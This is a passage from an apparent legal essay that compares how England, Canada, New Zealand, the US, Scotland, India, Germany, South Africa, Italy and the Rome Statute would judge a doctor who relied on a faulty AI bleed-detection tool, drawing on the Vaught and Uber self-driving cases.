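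A doctor may also know the facts without seeing what they mean. *R v G* requires awareness of the risk itself, so reading the words "stiff neck" is not enough if she never connected them with a bleed. A jury could infer that she made the connection, since any emergency doctor knows it. She also need not have put the thought into words. The Law Commission's 1996 report quotes Antony Duff's point that a driver knows the state of the road without silently describing it to herself. This is persuasive for driving, where the driver's actions show what she knows, but harder to apply to a doctor who sent home a patient with a textbook warning sign, because her actions suggest that she had not understood the danger.

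### Avoiding knowledge and forgetting it

Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting that something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and held that the defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The usual example is a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking inside.

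Courts use the doctrine mainly for crimes that require knowledge. It adds little to recklessness, because someone who suspects a danger is already aware of a risk. If the CT doctor heard from colleagues that the tool was missing bleeds, and deleted the notice unread so that she could keep using the tool, her suspicion would be enough to show that she was aware of a risk. English judges have reached similar results without a separate doctrine. In *Parker* (1977), a man who slammed down a telephone receiver in a temper and broke it was guilty of criminal damage, because he had closed his mind to an obvious risk.

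The doctor in Variant 2 was wilfully blind only if she suspected that the scan would show blood and avoided opening it for that reason. The unopened scan does not prove this, and she much more likely thought the tool had made looking unnecessary.

The case is harder when a professional skips the training and never reads the manual because she finds them boring, not because she fears what she might learn about the tool's limits. The prosecution could argue that she knew she had no idea how often the tool failed, and so could not honestly have believed it was safe. She could reply that the hospital had approved the tool and she assumed somebody had checked it. If the jury thinks she may have believed the risk was low for that reason, she is probably not reckless.

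This gives doctors an incentive to ignore notices about a tool's flaws, because relying on the tool can become reckless once they have read one. A gross negligence standard avoids this problem if a competent doctor would have read the notice.

Forgetting also helps the defendant. Suppose the doctor in Variant 3 had read the notice in January and completely forgotten it by June. In *Stephenson* (1979), the Court of Appeal said that the risk must have entered the defendant's mind, but that he can still be reckless if he then suppressed it. This covers someone who pushes a worry aside, but probably not someone who fails to remember a warning when it matters. The notice she read in January concerned the tool, and in June she did not think of any danger to this patient.

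The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people could deserve punishment for forgetting. His example was a signalman who forgets to pull the signal. If the signalman had a normal ability to remember and a fair opportunity to use it, Hart saw no reason to excuse him just because he "didn't think". Duff adds that forgetting can show how little a person cares, as when a bridegroom misses his wedding because he forgot about it in the pub.

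The Law Commission found these arguments persuasive where the risk was of death or serious injury, the danger was obvious, and the person was capable of seeing it. But even if these arguments justify punishing some people who were unaware of a risk, they do not show that those people were aware of it. A tired doctor who forgets one notice among hundreds is also a much less convincing example of indifference than the bridegroom.

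### Whether automation bias removes awareness

Automation bias often prevents a doctor from noticing danger, so it can be a complete answer to an allegation of recklessness. If she misses blood on a scan because the tool has reported none, she is not aware of it. The readers in the NHS screening experiment could say the same. They would need only a reasonable possibility that they had not seen the danger, whereas under a negligence test they would have to argue that the mistake was understandable.

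The bias does not always have this effect. A doctor may notice the stiff neck, worry about a bleed, and then feel reassured by the tool. The risk did enter her mind, as *Stephenson* requires, but it matters why she set it aside. If she concluded that the tool had ruled out a bleed, she was mistaken about the risk and probably not reckless. If she still had doubts and used the report as an excuse to move on to the next patient, she knew she was taking a chance.

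These two doctors look the same to an observer, because both read the notes, saw "no bleed" and sent the patient home. Like the pilots with false memories, the second doctor may later sincerely believe that her state of mind was the same as the first doctor's.

General training is unlikely to be enough for the prosecution to prove awareness. The ChatGPT trial suggests that a doctor who has learned that AI makes mistakes may still not suspect one when it happens. A specific warning at the right moment, such as a message that the tool often misses this kind of bleed, would be much better evidence.

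### The four variants

English law has no modern statutory definition of recklessness for killing, so the Law Commission's 1996 draft, which covers risks of death or serious injury, is a useful guide.

| Variant | What she was aware of | Reckless? | Grossly negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no warning) | The tool's ordinary chance of error | No | No |
| 2 (unread scan) | Depends on whether she took in the warning signs | Only if she saw the danger | Possibly, but a jury would probably acquit |
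| 3 (known flaw) | A greater than usual chance of error | Yes, unless the queue justified the risk | Possibly, if a risk of about 1% is serious and obvious |
| 4 (overruling) | Depends on how sure she was about the calcium | Only if she had real doubts | Probably not |

The two tests differ most clearly over Variants 2 and 3. Under a recklessness test, the complacent doctor in Variant 2 is not liable if she never thought of the danger, however poor her care was. The test would also have given Misra and Srivastava a strong defence, since both said they did not realise how ill their patient was. Griffiths and Sanders note that juries have convicted doctors of gross negligence manslaughter without evidence of recklessness, for a momentary but major error such as miscalculating a dose of diamorphine.

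In Variant 3, recklessness could be the easier charge to prove, because the prosecution would not have to show that the risk of death was serious and obvious or that the doctor's conduct was truly exceptionally bad. If she knew that the tool missed this kind of bleed and she could have opened the scan in a minute, taking even a 1% risk was probably unreasonable. The Model Penal Code would protect her more, because a jury might decide that the risk was not substantial or that relying on the tool in a crowded department was not a gross deviation. So a recklessness test is not always more lenient towards professionals, and much depends on the definition a country adopts.

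Whether the Variant 3 doctor deserves more blame than the Variant 2 doctor is debatable. When the Law Commission consulted on a separate offence of reckless killing, five respondents, three of them judges, objected that there was no clear difference in blame between recklessness and gross carelessness. The Commission replied that the worst person who knowingly takes a risk is more culpable than the worst person who fails to notice one. That seems right, but neither doctor is among the worst cases. The Variant 3 doctor took a risk of about 1% because other patients were waiting, while the Variant 2 doctor ignored textbook signs of a deadly condition.

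Variant 4 has another odd result. Suppose the doctor was only 90% sure that the bright patch was calcium. She knew there was a 10% chance of a bleed and, on the earlier assumption that 40% of missed bleeds are fatal, about a 4% chance that the man would die. Sending him home without a second opinion could well be reckless. A more arrogant doctor who felt certain about the same patch would not be reckless, because she was not aware of any risk.

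## Intermediate and lower fault tests in other legal systems

Some legal systems use tests other than gross negligence and recklessness. Courts in Canada and New Zealand consider how far the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person. Germany and South Africa punish ordinary negligence that causes death, while the International Criminal Court usually requires more than recklessness. The CT doctor could therefore be guilty in one court but not in another on the same facts.

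### Measuring the departure from reasonable care

In Canada, the doctor would probably face a charge of criminal negligence causing death. The Criminal Code requires "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. To establish this, the prosecution has to prove a "marked and substantial" departure from what a reasonable person would have done in her circumstances. Despite the word "reckless", it does not have to prove that she saw the risk.

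The leading case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Javanmardi* (2019), involved a product with a hidden defect. Mitra Javanmardi, a naturopath in Quebec, had given patients intravenous nutrients for many years without causing an infection. In June 2008 she treated Roger Matern, an 84-year-old man with heart disease. The vial she used for him contained bacteria, although two other patients had received nutrients from it that day without a reaction. Matern died within a day. The injection was illegal because Quebec allows only physicians to give such treatment.

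The trial judge acquitted Javanmardi, who had trained in giving injections, bought the nutrients from a reputable pharmacy, stored them as the pharmacist instructed and taken sufficient precautions against contamination. An appeal court set the acquittals aside, reasoning that an injection is dangerous whoever gives it. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittals by five votes to two. The majority held that a defendant's personal characteristics do not change the standard of care, but that training and experience can help show how a reasonable person would have carried out the activity.

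Mak, the Hong Kong beauty-centre doctor, also gave a patient a contaminated product, but she went to prison for it. The outcomes seem to differ because Javanmardi had more reason to trust her supplier. She had years of safe results with a familiar treatment, while Mak relied on a laboratory to make an experimental one safe. The doctor in Variant 1 is closer to Javanmardi if her hospital chose a properly tested tool.

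In Variant 2, a Canadian court could easily find a marked departure, which is enough for dangerous driving. It is harder to predict whether the court would also find the departure substantial. York University's *R v Javanmardi* (2019), a commentary on the case, describes continuing uncertainty about how far a person must depart from the standard. A Canadian prosecutor would have one advantage over an English one, because the Canadian offence refers to lives or safety and does not require a serious and obvious risk of death.

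New Zealand adopted its departure test after convicting a doctor for a mistake that other people had helped to cause. Yogasakaran, an anaesthetist, needed the drug doxapram in an emergency. According to the summary of *R v Yogasakaran* (1990) in the New Zealand Law Reports, he took the wrong drug, dopamine, from the correct drawer, and the patient died. *The Criminal Culpability of Health-Care Practitioners in South Africa* (Dweba, Lerm and Gumboh, 2025) explains that someone had put the two drugs in the same container. At the time, New Zealand required only ordinary negligence, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

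Several more prosecutions followed, and a group of surgeons and anaesthetists campaigned for a higher threshold for everyone, including drivers. Sir Duncan McMullin, who reviewed the law for the government, argued that a higher threshold would make doctors more likely to report mistakes and less likely to refuse risky treatments. In 1997 New Zealand's Parliament added section 150A to the Crimes Act. The current wording, from the *Crimes Amendment Act (No 3) 2011*, requires "a major departure from the standard of care expected of a reasonable person". According to Dweba and colleagues, such prosecutions have since become rare.

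Yogasakaran made much the same mistake as a doctor who accepts a false "no bleed" report. He trusted a system that normally put the right drug in the right place, and he did not make a quick check that would have exposed the error. Under section 150A, the emergency and the misplaced drug would help him argue that his departure from the standard of care was not major. The doctor in Variant 2 has a weaker argument, because the patient's notes gave her a reason to check.

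Neither departure test requires jurors to decide whether the conduct deserved criminal punishment, so both avoid the most circular part of the English test. They are still vague, since "major" and "substantial" do not specify how large the departure must be. But a court can apply them by comparing the doctor's conduct with good practice, without also deciding what the criminal law is for.

The US Model Penal Code combines a departure test with a minimum level of risk. A person is negligent if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and her failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Causing death this way is negligent homicide, a lesser crime than reckless manslaughter. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, a study of criminal liability for self-driving vehicles, point out that the Code requires the same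 kind of risk for recklessness and negligence. The two differ in whether the person was aware of the risk.

New York's definition closely follows the Code's. In *People v Boutin* (1990), a truck driver hit a police car stopped on a highway with its lights flashing, killing two people. The state's highest court overturned his conviction for criminally negligent homicide. It held that failing to perceive a risk of death is not enough to convict unless the conduct that caused the risk was seriously blameworthy. The driver had failed to see the car but had not been speeding or drinking.

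*Boutin* would help a doctor who looked at a scan and missed the blood. In Variant 2, the prosecution would answer that the doctor chose not to look. It would still have to show that a 3.1% risk of death was substantial. That is plausible but far from certain, given how clear the warning signs were and how easy the check was.

### Scotland

Scotland has no offence of gross negligence manslaughter. Its nearest equivalent is culpable homicide, and the older cases describe the required fault in terms that could mean either gross negligence or recklessness. In *Paton v HM Advocate* (1936), a driving case, the court required gross or wicked negligence, or something close to "a criminal indifference to consequences". In *Transco v HM Advocate* (2003), a case about a gas explosion that killed a family of four, the court stressed that the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind.

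It is less clear whether that state of mind must include awareness of the risk. Dweba and colleagues say the accused must have known of the risk, but they also describe the offence as covering extreme carelessness. A draft code they quote would have treated a person as reckless if she ought to have been aware of an obvious and serious risk. In 2020 a member of the Scottish Parliament introduced a bill to create separate statutory offences based on recklessness and gross negligence, but it did not pass.

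There are few medical cases to settle the point. Dweba and colleagues cite only one modern prosecution of a doctor, Katy McAllister, who was acquitted in 2017. The case concerned a friend's death from drugs, so it is little guide to how the law applies to hospital care. The Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service, must also consider whether prosecuting a health professional is in the public interest. The low number of cases may therefore be due to prosecutors' caution as much as to the fault test.

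If awareness is necessary, the complacent doctor in Variant 2 is probably not guilty. The doctor in Variant 3 knew of the flaw, but a prosecutor would still have to show indifference. Her best answer would again be that the waiting room was crowded.

### India's special rule for doctors

India's statute punishes causing death by a "rash or negligent act". In *Jacob Mathew* (2005), the Supreme Court of India required the negligence to be "gross", a word the statute does not use. A patient who was struggling to breathe had died after the hospital failed to provide a working oxygen cylinder. The court ended the criminal case against the doctor, although the hospital might still have had to pay compensation.

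The judgment warned against blaming "the last identifiable element in the chain of causation". It also said that a surgeon whose hands shake from fear of prosecution cannot operate well. A court must judge a doctor by the knowledge available at the time of treatment, and may not infer criminal negligence simply because the accident is hard to explain otherwise. Each of these points would help a doctor who had relied on an AI tool.

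The test is very protective of defendants. As the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2023) restated it, the prosecution must show that "no medical professional in his ordinary senses and prudence" would have acted as the defendant did. The danger must also have made the resulting injury "most likely imminent". Read literally, that wording requires much more than the serious and obvious risk of death in English law. Even the doctor who combined Variants 2 and 3, by ignoring both the warning signs and the notice, exposed her patient to an 18% risk of death, which is too low to count as "most likely".

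The first requirement also gives great weight to what other doctors do. If many competent doctors skip the scan after a "no bleed" report, it is hard to say that none would. This comes close to excusing a failing because it is common, but Indian judges may not always apply the words so literally.

India replaced its colonial penal code in July 2024, according to India Code's *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (2023). Section 106 of the new code keeps the words "rash or negligent act", so the *Jacob Mathew* reading probably still applies. The maximum sentence rises from two years to five, but LatestLaws' *BNS Section 106. Causing death by negligence* sets out an exception that keeps it at two for a registered medical practitioner "while performing medical procedure". The head of the Indian Medical Association had hoped for more, and The Tribune quotes him asking the government to honour the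 Home Minister's statement in parliament about freeing doctors from criminal liability for negligent deaths.

Reading a tool's output and sending a patient home may not count as a medical procedure. If it does not, the CT doctor could face the higher maximum even though she was doing a doctor's job. She would still have a procedural safeguard. The Deccan Herald's *The criminal liability of doctors under new code* explains that the authorities must obtain an opinion from another competent doctor before proceeding against a doctor.

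### Ordinary negligence in Germany and South Africa

Section 222 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who negligently causes a death with a fine or up to five years in prison. The negligence does not have to be gross. A court asks whether the defendant breached the required standard of care and could have foreseen the death, and whether she was personally capable of meeting that standard. Someone can be negligent in accepting work that she should know is beyond her.

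South Africa's offence of culpable homicide has a similarly low threshold. Dweba and colleagues explain that the test for negligence is the same as in a civil claim, so even a slight departure from reasonable care can support a conviction. Courts have convicted doctors for giving a blood transfusion to the wrong patient and for failing to place a breathing tube correctly. The South African Law Reform Commission is reviewing the law, and Dweba and colleagues want the law to require gross negligence or recklessness.

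Under either country's test, the doctor in Variant 2 would probably be guilty. She had clear warning signs and an easy way to check, and her lawyers could no longer argue that the mistake was serious but not gross. The doctor in Variant 3 would need to show that the queue made it reasonable to rely on a tool with a known flaw. Even the doctor in Variant 4 would be at risk of conviction, because a careful doctor might well have asked a colleague about the bright patch.

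These systems must also distinguish conscious negligence from *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. Giannini and Kwik describe the consciously negligent person as someone who notices the danger but unreasonably assumes that everything will be all right. The doctor in Variant 3 fits that description. If a court found that she had accepted that her patient might die, she could be guilty of an intentional killing.

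South African prosecutors have brought murder charges against doctors over patients' deaths. Dweba and colleagues think such cases are unlikely to succeed, because the prosecution would have to prove that the doctor foresaw the death and reconciled herself to it. Even with a low threshold for negligence, then, courts must still examine what a doctor was thinking when the charge is murder.

German law softens its low threshold in practice. Prosecutors can drop less serious cases, sometimes in return for a payment. Doctors can also rely on the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*). It began in traffic law, where a driver with right of way may assume that others will give way unless there are signs that they won't. German courts extended the principle to professionals who divide work between them. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice held that a surgeon and an anaesthetist may each generally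 rely on the other to do their part properly.

The protection ends when there is a concrete reason for doubt. For example, a surgeon cannot keep trusting an anaesthetist who is visibly drunk. A senior doctor who delegates work to a trainee must still choose, instruct and supervise the trainee properly.

### Whether a doctor may trust a machine like a colleague

If a radiologist had reported "no bleed", the CT doctor could normally have relied on the report. It is disputed whether a German court should treat the tool's report the same way.

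The practical argument for doing so is strong. The principle exists because people cannot divide work if everyone must repeat everyone else's. A well-tested tool may also be more reliable than a tired trainee, whose report a doctor could have trusted. If she had to reread every scan, she would lose much of the time the tool saves.

The objection is that the principle of trust concerns responsible people. A doctor may assume that her colleague will do his job partly because he has a legal duty to and can be punished if he doesn't, but a machine has no duties. She also can't ask the tool whether it is sure, or tell it about the patient's stiff neck.

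One could reply that she is really trusting the people who built, tested and approved the tool, and they do have duties. But they can vouch only for how the tool performs under certain conditions, and none of them has looked at this man's scan. Her trust should therefore extend only to the uses and patients for which they had evidence.

On that basis, extending the principle changes little in the four variants. It protects the doctor in Variant 1, who was not negligent anyway. It does not help in Variants 2 and 3, where the warning signs and the notice gave concrete reasons for doubt, or in Variant 4, where the doctor did not rely on the tool. The principle would matter most if the blood was plain to see, nothing else pointed to a bleed, and the doctor never opened the scan. In England *Rose* would probably protect her. In Germany her defence might depend on whether she was entitled to trust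 the tool as she would a radiologist.

In *Navigating Criminal Liability in an Era of AI-Assisted Medicine*, Mrčela and Vuletić (2025) take the stricter view that the standard of care applies to people, that AI is legally a tool under the professional's control, and that its contribution to a mistake cannot absolve her. In support, they cite Croatian law, which has a separate offence for medical treatment that departs severely from professional standards.

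The test case is an accident at Evanston Hospital in Illinois, which had a radiotherapy machine modified to treat small targets in the brain. Radiation leaked around a metal cone meant to contain the beam, and two patients received overdoses. The screen did not clearly display the settings, and a metal tray hid the opening from view. Nobody faced charges or a lawsuit.

Mrčela and Vuletić would ask whether the operators knew or should have known about the modification, and whether they tested the machine before using it. They also think the missing settings should have alarmed the operators. These are sensible questions under any negligence test. But Mrčela and Vuletić also say that the person in charge is responsible for the system's proper functioning "at all times". Taken literally, that would make a doctor liable for defects she could not have discovered. This is strict liability, and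 it contradicts their own requirement of a breach of care.

One proposal would change the rules for future systems that work more independently. If a hospital used AI to do something beyond human ability, the responsibility of the people behind the system would end once the authorities had tested and approved it. If the hospital used AI mainly to save time or money, deploying it could itself be an offence if the AI made a mistake and harmed or endangered a patient. This distinction is hard to apply because many tools do both. A bleed detector, for example, can speed up the work and also find bleeds that trainees miss.

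### Foreseeing a failure nobody can explain

Giannini and Kwik are more worried that negligence law will fail to identify anyone who deserves blame. Someone who drives with defective brakes can foresee a crash without understanding hydraulics, but the owner of a self-driving car may be unable to foresee that a reflection from a rooftop will confuse it. She knows only that something might go wrong, as everyone who uses a machine does.

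Legal systems differ over how specifically a defendant must have been able to foresee the harm. A court might ask whether a driver could have foreseen harm to the particular family that was hit, harm to some pedestrian, or just harm of some kind. An opaque system makes the narrower questions harder to answer, because the user and the designer may both be unaware of what will trigger a failure.

This is a serious problem for self-driving cars, which can fail in countless ways. It is less serious for the CT tool, which has one task and can make only two basic mistakes, missing a bleed or reporting one that isn't there. The doctor can foresee what will happen to a patient if the tool misses a bleed, even though she cannot foresee why it will fail. So opacity does little to prevent a negligence conviction in Variants 2 and 3.

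Giannini and Kwik also doubt that a duty to supervise the machine solves the problem. Automation can make a driver inattentive, and the driver may have only seconds to take over when the system fails. The CT doctor, by contrast, had time to open the scan, unless the department was overwhelmed.

### Italy: guidelines, serious fault and actual control

Italy also punishes negligent killing, but it gives doctors a limited exemption. Under Article 590-sexies of the Penal Code, added in 2017, a doctor who causes death through lack of skill (*imperizia*) escapes punishment if she followed official guidelines, or accepted good practice where there are none, and they were suitable for the patient. In the *Mariotti* judgment, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that the exemption covers only slight fault in carrying out suitable guidelines. It does not cover carelessness,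 rashness, or choosing the wrong guideline.

The exemption would do little to help the doctors in Variants 2 and 3. Leaving the scan unopened was careless, and relying on a tool with a known flaw was arguably rash, but neither was a failure of skill. The doctor in Variant 4 has a better claim, because she looked at the scan and misread it. She would still have to show that she had followed suitable guidelines, which might have required a second opinion.

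In September 2025, the Italian government approved a bill to extend this protection. A health professional who followed suitable guidelines or good practice would be punishable only for serious fault, whatever the kind of carelessness. Courts would also have to consider conditions such as staff shortages, urgency and the difficulty of the case. The bill would help the doctor with a crowded waiting room only if guidelines allowed her to rely on the tool.

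Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, leaves medical decisions to doctors and gives the government twelve months to issue decrees on the unlawful use of AI. The decrees are to include criteria for criminal responsibility that take account of how much control the person actually had over the system.

Calderonio (2023), in *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, analyses AI under the Italian Penal Code's rules on causation and fault. He argues that a user's action can cause harm through an AI system in an unbroken chain, while the mental link between the user and the harm breaks because she cannot fully predict the output. A court that considered only causation, and not the user's control, would therefore blame her for too much.

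Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a doctor's control over an AI system can be merely formal. They imagine a clinic that makes its doctors review the system's suggestions and then gives them more patients because reviewing is supposed to be quick. The doctors end up approving almost everything and risk taking blame that belongs partly to the clinic and the manufacturer.

In Variant 2 the doctor had real control if she had a moment to open the scan, though in the imagined clinic she might not have it. But control cannot replace fault, because a doctor with complete control over her decision can still make a reasonable mistake. The control criterion is better suited to excusing people than to convicting them.

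### Military targeting and the Rome Statute

Soldiers also use opaque recommendations, and war crimes can require a much higher level of fault. Suppose an operator accepts a system's advice that a building is a military target, and the attack kills civilians sheltering there. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as death, she must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

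The court's judges have generally read those last words to mean virtual certainty. In *Bemba* (2009), they held that Article 30 excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. Under the default rule, an operator is therefore not guilty merely because she followed a recommendation knowing that one in ten is wrong. She does not know that this attack will kill civilians, and she may sincerely believe it won't.

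Some lawyers think the war crime of attacking civilians should cover recklessness. The Rome Statute refers to "intentionally directing attacks" against them, and Article 30's default requirement of intent and knowledge applies only where the law does not provide otherwise. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a similar crime under its own law covered recklessness. Marta Bo's 2021 article on autonomous weapons examines this mental element and the responsibility gap that may follow if knowingly taking a risk is not enough for a conviction.

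Including recklessness would allow courts to convict an operator who suspected that a building was full of civilians and approved the strike anyway. The argument against this is that the Statute's drafters chose demanding words, and a criminal court should not weaken them because a new technology makes proof difficult. Even those who accept risk-taking as a form of intent disagree about how much risk is necessary. Giannini and Kwik cite research showing that, for *dolus eventualis*, Dutch law requires a considerable chance of the result, while German law requires only a chance, which the person must also accept.

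Article 28 sets a lower fault standard for military commanders whose subordinates commit crimes, because it covers a commander who should have known about the crimes. But a targeting system is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so the rule does not obviously apply to a commander who trusted the system's recommendation.

### The four variants compared

The doctor in Variant 1 would probably be innocent under every test, since relying on the tool was reasonable. The table gives the likely results for the other variants. The last row applies the Rome Statute's default rule to the same facts only for comparison, because the International Criminal Court does not try medical cases.

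| System | Fault required | Variant 2 (unread scan) | Variant 3 (known flaw) | Variant 4 (overruling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Marked and substantial departure | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
| New Zealand | Major departure | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
| US Model Penal Code (negligent homicide) | Gross deviation in failing to perceive a substantial risk | Uncertain | Probably not guilty if a 1% risk is not substantial | Probably not guilty |
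| Scotland | Recklessness or criminal indifference | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
| India | Gross negligence, with injury "most likely imminent" | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Germany | Ordinary negligence, limited by the principle of trust | Probably guilty | Probably guilty unless the queue justified the risk | Possibly guilty |
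| South Africa | Ordinary negligence | Probably guilty | Probably guilty unless the queue justified the risk | Possibly guilty |
| Italy | Negligence, with an exemption for some errors of skill | Probably guilty | Probably guilty unless the queue justified the risk | Possibly guilty, depending on the guidelines |
| Rome Statute (default rule) | Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

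## Cases against people who relied on automated systems

No prosecution of a clinician for acting on AI advice appears in news reports or published cases up to early December 2026. One may still be under way, since Griffiths and Sanders found prosecutions of doctors that the press had never reported. Fatal cases also move slowly. In the two best-known American cases about automated systems, prosecutors charged a nurse more than a year after her patient's death and a test driver two and a half years after a crash, so a doctor who followed a wrong output in 2026 might not face a charge until 2028.

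For now, the more immediate legal danger is civil rather than criminal. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That would worry the doctor in Variant 4. The closest criminal cases involve a nurse and several drivers. Some lawyers have also risked punishment for contempt of court after citing cases that did not exist.

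### RaDonda Vaught and the medication cabinet

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain injury at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. She needed a scan, and a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get the sedative Versed to calm her. Vaught used a computerised cabinet that dispenses many different drugs and took vecuronium by mistake. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, and Murphey stopped breathing.

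Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022) describes the events set out in the court documents. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet's search function, not realising that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not come up, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs and typed "VE" again, which brought up vecuronium. She then overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about the paralysing drug. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder, so she had to mix it before injecting it. The bottle cap also carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent.

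The cabinet's design made the mistake easier. In *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*, the patient safety organisation ECRI criticises a system that let users bring up such a dangerous drug by entering just two letters. Nurses could not search by brand and generic name at the same time, and the radiology unit had no barcode technology. Doctors could still order the sedative as Versed, a brand discontinued in 2003.

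Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, and the jury could also consider the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide. Tennessee defines recklessness and criminal negligence much as the Model Penal Code does (FindLaw, *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-11-302*), so the charges differed mainly in whether Vaught had been aware of the danger or merely should have been. The TBA Law Blog explains that even the lesser charge required considerably more than the negligence needed for civil damages.

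Vaught's lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that she could not have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she honestly believed she had the right drug. Vaught had told the state nursing board that she became "complacent" and "distracted" and did not double-check. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide (KFF Health News, *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*, 2022).

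Jurors do not explain their verdicts, and some may have chosen the lesser charge out of sympathy. But the verdict is what the two definitions would produce if jurors thought Vaught had not noticed the danger but should have. The trial is therefore the best real example of how much the choice of fault test can matter to a professional who makes a mistake while using a machine.

The prosecution had difficulty finding something that Vaught had done knowingly. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that prosecutors treated the override as the reckless act. Vaught had overridden the cabinet on purpose, but she said that the hospital had told nurses to do so to get around delays, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A former Vanderbilt nurse testified for the prosecution that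 all the nurses were experiencing delays and could use overrides to avoid them. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death.

If overrides were routine, Vaught's use of one does not show that she knew this patient was in unusual danger. Likewise, a doctor's knowledge that her AI tool is sometimes wrong does not show that she knew a particular patient was in unusual danger.

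One prosecutor compared Vaught to someone driving with her eyes closed. The comparison suits recklessness better than the verdict, because a driver who closes her eyes knows she cannot see the road. Vaught apparently thought she had picked up the right drug. The doctor in Variant 2 falls between the driver and Vaught, since she knows she has not opened the scan but may believe the "no bleed" report makes opening it unnecessary.

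The jury also convicted Vaught of gross neglect of an impaired adult, which carried three to six years, compared with one to two for the homicide. A Tennessee offence with matching wording, in Justia's *§ 71-6-119. Physical abuse or gross negligence* (2018), applies to someone who "knowingly, other than by accidental means" grossly neglects such an adult. If this was the offence, jurors could reject recklessness and still find knowing neglect, because the neglect charge concerned the period after the injection, when Vaught allegedly failed to monitor Murphey properly. Vaught could have known that she had left Murphey even if she didn't know that she had given her the wrong drug.

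KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the judge gave Vaught three years' probation and ordered her conviction expunged if she completed it. Vaught had already lost her nursing license. One travel nurse who followed the trial said she would no longer use overrides for anything beyond basic saline, even if this delayed patients' care. This is only one nurse's reaction, but it shows how a prosecution can discourage a practice without making it safer.

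An English court might well have reached the same result under gross negligence. Vaught's lawyers could have cited *Rose* to argue that jurors must ignore what she would have learned by reading the label, but the warnings were on her screen, so a competent nurse would have known of the danger without any further check. Her lawyers might have done better on causation. A neurologist testified that the brain injury could have been the sole cause of death, and the medical examiner could not say how much vecuronium Murphey had received.

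### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take control if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

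The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert her during that second. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. Uber had also turned off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

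Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for long periods. Authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. She looked up about a second before the crash.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. It criticised Uber for doing too little to address this complacency. These findings concern the cause of the crash, since the agency does not decide who is legally to blame.

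Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Arizona's test for that offence is much like Tennessee's test for criminal negligence, so they would not have had to prove that she was aware of the risk. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a higher level of fault than the original charge required, although it does not require a death. Defendants often accept a plea deal because of the likely sentence, so her plea is weak evidence that she was aware of the risk.

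In one respect, her case is more like the CT case than Vaught's is. The system failed to flag a danger, and the lack of an alert could have reassured her the way a "no bleed" report reassures a doctor. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona State law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. On the NTSB's findings, however, she did not have to, because she had several seconds and street lights lit the road.

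It is less clear whether people can keep watching a road when the car rarely needs their help. The automation experiments suggest that their attention will sometimes drift, and it would be harsh to punish someone for that alone. But looking at a phone is a choice, more like leaving a scan unopened than missing faint blood on it.

Vasquez also had more reason for caution than most users of automated systems. Uber employed her because the system was still under development and expected to fail at times. A doctor who uses a hospital-approved tool can reasonably assume that somebody has tested it.

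### Drivers using Tesla's systems

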